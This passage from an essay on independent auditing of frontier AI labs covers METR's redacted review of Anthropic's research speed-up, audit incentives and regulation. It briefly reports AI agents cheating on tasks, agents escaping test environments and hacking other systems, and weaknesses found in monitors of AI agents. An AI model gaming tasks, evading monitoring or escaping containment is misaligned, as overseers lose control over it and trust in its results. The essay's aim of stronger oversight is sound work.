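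The other two came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect, and a model could do much of that work before the public knew it existed. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

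Anthropic thus had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, yet it left the review alone and cut the assessment heavily. The difference in access probably explains this. Jurkovic and colleagues had read one report, whereas the November team had spent eleven weeks with benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staff who could explain them. A company will want to remove more from an evaluator's report when the evaluator has seen more of its trade secrets.

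*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), summarises what METR could still say. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main statistical analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

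METR also estimated, subjectively, that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8 if the overall factor is 2, 1.2 if it is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

Those ranges help in judging what Anthropic told the public in August. According to Brinsa, the public version of its risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

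Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was 1.97, and by that estimate the public statement was accurate. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody could measure the speed-up that precisely. The statement therefore gave a misleading impression, and only someone with access to the private report could have noticed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

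METR had reviewed an earlier version of the same argument in May, with a similar result. Anthropic had concluded in February that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's report alone, but was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

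### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor's verdict applies only to the version of the model they examined. OpenAI replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after testing by SecureBio, which is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. That change improved the model, but a developer could also make a model worse after an auditor had approved it.

An auditor could detect a substituted model with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. The auditor could record the code during testing, and someone with access to the company's servers could compare it with the released model's code. The fingerprint does not cover the instructions, filters and other software around the model. These can matter just as much, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.1's results in Anthropic's app and with direct access showed. According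 to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says of agents that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. An auditor therefore has to record the whole set-up.

The auditor also needs the full results, including the individual responses. In the invented test from the opening section, a lenient grader passed 490 of the new model's 500 responses, including six that should have failed. An auditor with only the summary would have no reason to doubt the 2.0% failure rate. Reading 50 of the passed responses, chosen at random, would give the auditor a 48% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 200 would give a 96% chance. The miscounted survey answer was a mistake of this kind, and METR could catch it because it had more than Anthropic's summary.

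Auditors also need to know about tests the company would rather not disclose, and a list of tests filed in advance would help. In the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR more than it had expected but could decline individual requests. The public can learn from a refusal if the auditor is allowed to report it.

Even an auditor with complete records can miss a danger by not looking hard enough. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An October entry in METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. These exercises show that the companies' own staff had missed weaknesses, but not how many remain.

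Two auditors could estimate how many flaws they have both missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose the auditors attack the same system separately, and one finds ten flaws and the other eight, with four in common. The second auditor has found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If that auditor also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is about 20. The two have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true total is probably higher, since both auditors will tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. But readers would still learn much more from this estimate than from a statement that testing was "extensive".

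For some dangers, nobody yet knows what thorough testing would involve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to do well on them.

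If Cotra is right, an auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests and reported them correctly without being able to confirm that the model is safe. Such an audit would still be useful, because most of the errors in the earlier cases, from the GPT-5 slides to the omitted browsing results, were in reporting. But a company could easily present a successful audit of its reporting as proof of safety.

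### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR goes further in some ways. It says it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does, however, get a significant amount of free model access from AI companies.

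Critics worry more about METR's social ties to AI companies than about its funding. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

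METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, published weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and said in November that the models might have crossed a warning threshold, all of which a captive auditor would be very unlikely to do. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in both of its reviews of research automation, which could mean either that the risk was low or that METR was being friendly. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if it receives no money.

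Accenture, the consulting company, has different conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

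The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to be audited every year by a private firm that they chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

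Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would comply. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest people.

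The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall at the worst polluters. This is a modest effect, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution levels follow a bell curve. It also depended on a regulator that could punish factories with very high readings, and honest audits might have changed nothing if nobody had acted on them.

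Some parts of the reform would transfer to AI better than others. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and an independent body could choose the auditor and set the fee. The repeat measurements would be even easier to copy, because a second team could rerun an automated test on exactly the same model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. If an auditor misreported 20 results and the second team repeated a random 10% of all tests, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one.

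Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified evaluators, though a fund could at least rotate them. Linking pay to accuracy would work only where somebody can establish the correct answer. The Gujarat auditors misreported a quantity that a second team could measure. Nobody can check a rating of "low" alignment risk that way, so a fund could pay an auditor for counting failures correctly but not for judging the risk correctly.

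The experiment also can't show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that copied only the cheapest change might get much less than the 80%.

### Publishing the findings and repeating the check

The November assessment shows that an auditor can be free to publish its conclusions but unable to support them in public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

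Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, Brinsa reports, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, since a company's safety case and its trade secrets overlap when the danger is the speed of its research. But Anthropic also benefits if the public can't examine evidence that its models are close to a threshold, so it is badly placed to be the only judge of what to redact. A referee accepted by both sides in advance could read the disputed passages and decide which need to stay hidden.

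An evaluator may be in a stronger position if it reports on several companies at once. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and three other developers gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without any right to approve it. They could control only the publication of non-public facts about themselves. Because the report covered several companies, no one company could be sure that withdrawing would prevent its publication.

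Any published verdict also goes out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within about five months, and loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards during that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when one of them changes. It recommends regular in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and new reviews after a release or a serious incident. Automated tests would run continuously on the parts that change from week to week.

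For example, an auditor's June report on Fable 5 might have said that its finding on biological misuse held only while the filters kept blocking the same types of request. When Anthropic loosened the filters in August, customers would have known without new tests that the finding no longer applied.

### Assurance levels and audit cards

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. An AAL-4 audit could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The paper recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and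 AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of its contributors work for METR or other organisations that test models, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits.

METR's November assessment seems to lie between the first two levels:

| Requirement | METR's assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | METR used records and interviews, and did not ask to run the unreleased models |
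| Full results and logs | More access than METR expected, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Thorough testing | Eleven weeks of work and several competing analyses, on a question with no standard method |
| Independent pay and appointment | No money from Anthropic, which nevertheless chose METR and controls its access |
| Freedom to publish | Main conclusions published, most of the key evidence redacted |
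| Repeated checks | METR's second look at the subject in six months |

METR had much more non-public information than AAL-1 requires, and it studied the company rather than one product. But it relied on records that Anthropic selected and supplied, so it could not have ruled out deception. The embedded team may come closer to AAL-2 if it can search for information itself.

Readers can make this kind of comparison only if the auditor describes the working conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format with six items: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the methods, the access, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for reviewing the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. STREAM covers similar ground for biological tests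 but concentrates on the test itself. From an audit card, readers would also learn whether the company could have vetoed the report. METR already puts its redaction terms at the top of its reviews.

### Testing without the company's help

An evaluator that needs no permission avoids most of these conflicts. In early December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

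System cards rarely allow such comparisons, because each developer chooses its own tests. xAI and Google could not have kept the bad results out of the tracker. However, the ranking depends on the choice of scenarios, and developers may learn to train for them. Small gaps near the top mean less than the gap of more than forty points between the leaders and the two worst models. Gray Swan also has some connection to the companies, since Anthropic cites one of its benchmarks in its system cards.

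An outsider also can't control what the company's servers do with a request. When benchmarkers tested Fable 5, its safeguards refused some questions and passed others to Opus 4.8. Suppose a new model fails 2% of the time and an older one 7%, and the company sends a fifth of requests to the older one. A tester would measure a 3% failure rate, which is accurate for the product but not for either model. Users can rely on that figure while the arrangement lasts. It would be a poor guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the new model, or to what the model does inside the company, where staff may use it without the same safeguards.

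External verification can also be slow. The psychiatric study of ChatGPT discussed earlier was more open than OpenAI's own figures on the subject, but it appeared more than six months after its tests, and OpenAI had changed the model by then.

Independent testers may also need legal protection, since a researcher who sends a chatbot hundreds of dangerous requests looks much like a criminal. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" to protect testing done in good faith and according to accepted practice. These would help with testing public products, but only the company can give access to its unreleased models and internal records, so outside tests can supplement an audit but not replace it.

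### Compulsory audits

Almost everything METR has done at Anthropic has depended on Anthropic's consent. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge of this kind lets each company choose its evaluator.

Illinois will go further. A law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the recent pace of releases, a developer could put out several models between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than any particular safety figure. Factories in Gujarat also had annual independent audits, but most of the violations never appeared in them. The results there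 suggest that much will also depend on who selects and pays the auditors.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without a company's invitation, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can restrict the model's sale in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, the Act meets the requirement about appointment better than any of the American arrangements, because the company doesn't choose the examiner and can't end the examination.

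The Commission's first cases may show how far its powers extend. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that is on sale but could not have examined it a month earlier, when the company was already using it.

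### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Anthropic's share of the Accenture programme is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, mostly from donors, which is a precarious way to fund work the public is supposed to rely on. The expense would be a greater burden for smaller developers, since a $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that only just counted as large under California's law.

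Secrecy is a more serious concern. Every outsider with access to a frontier company's systems gives thieves another way in, and evaluators are attractive targets. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on company computers inside Anthropic's offices should reduce the risk, because the evidence can stay in the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would have to trust the summary.

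Protecting secrets in this way worsens the shortage of auditors by limiting how many people can do the work. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, and six people at one company equal about a quarter of that number. Adding teams of the same size at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would bring the total to 30. Most people with the necessary experience work at the AI companies, so new auditors would have to come largely from there. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, along with a body to accredit and supervise audit firms, like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron.

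A long waiting period would protect independence but keep experienced people out of a field that badly needs them. Governments could ease the shortage by paying for training and secure posts. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.
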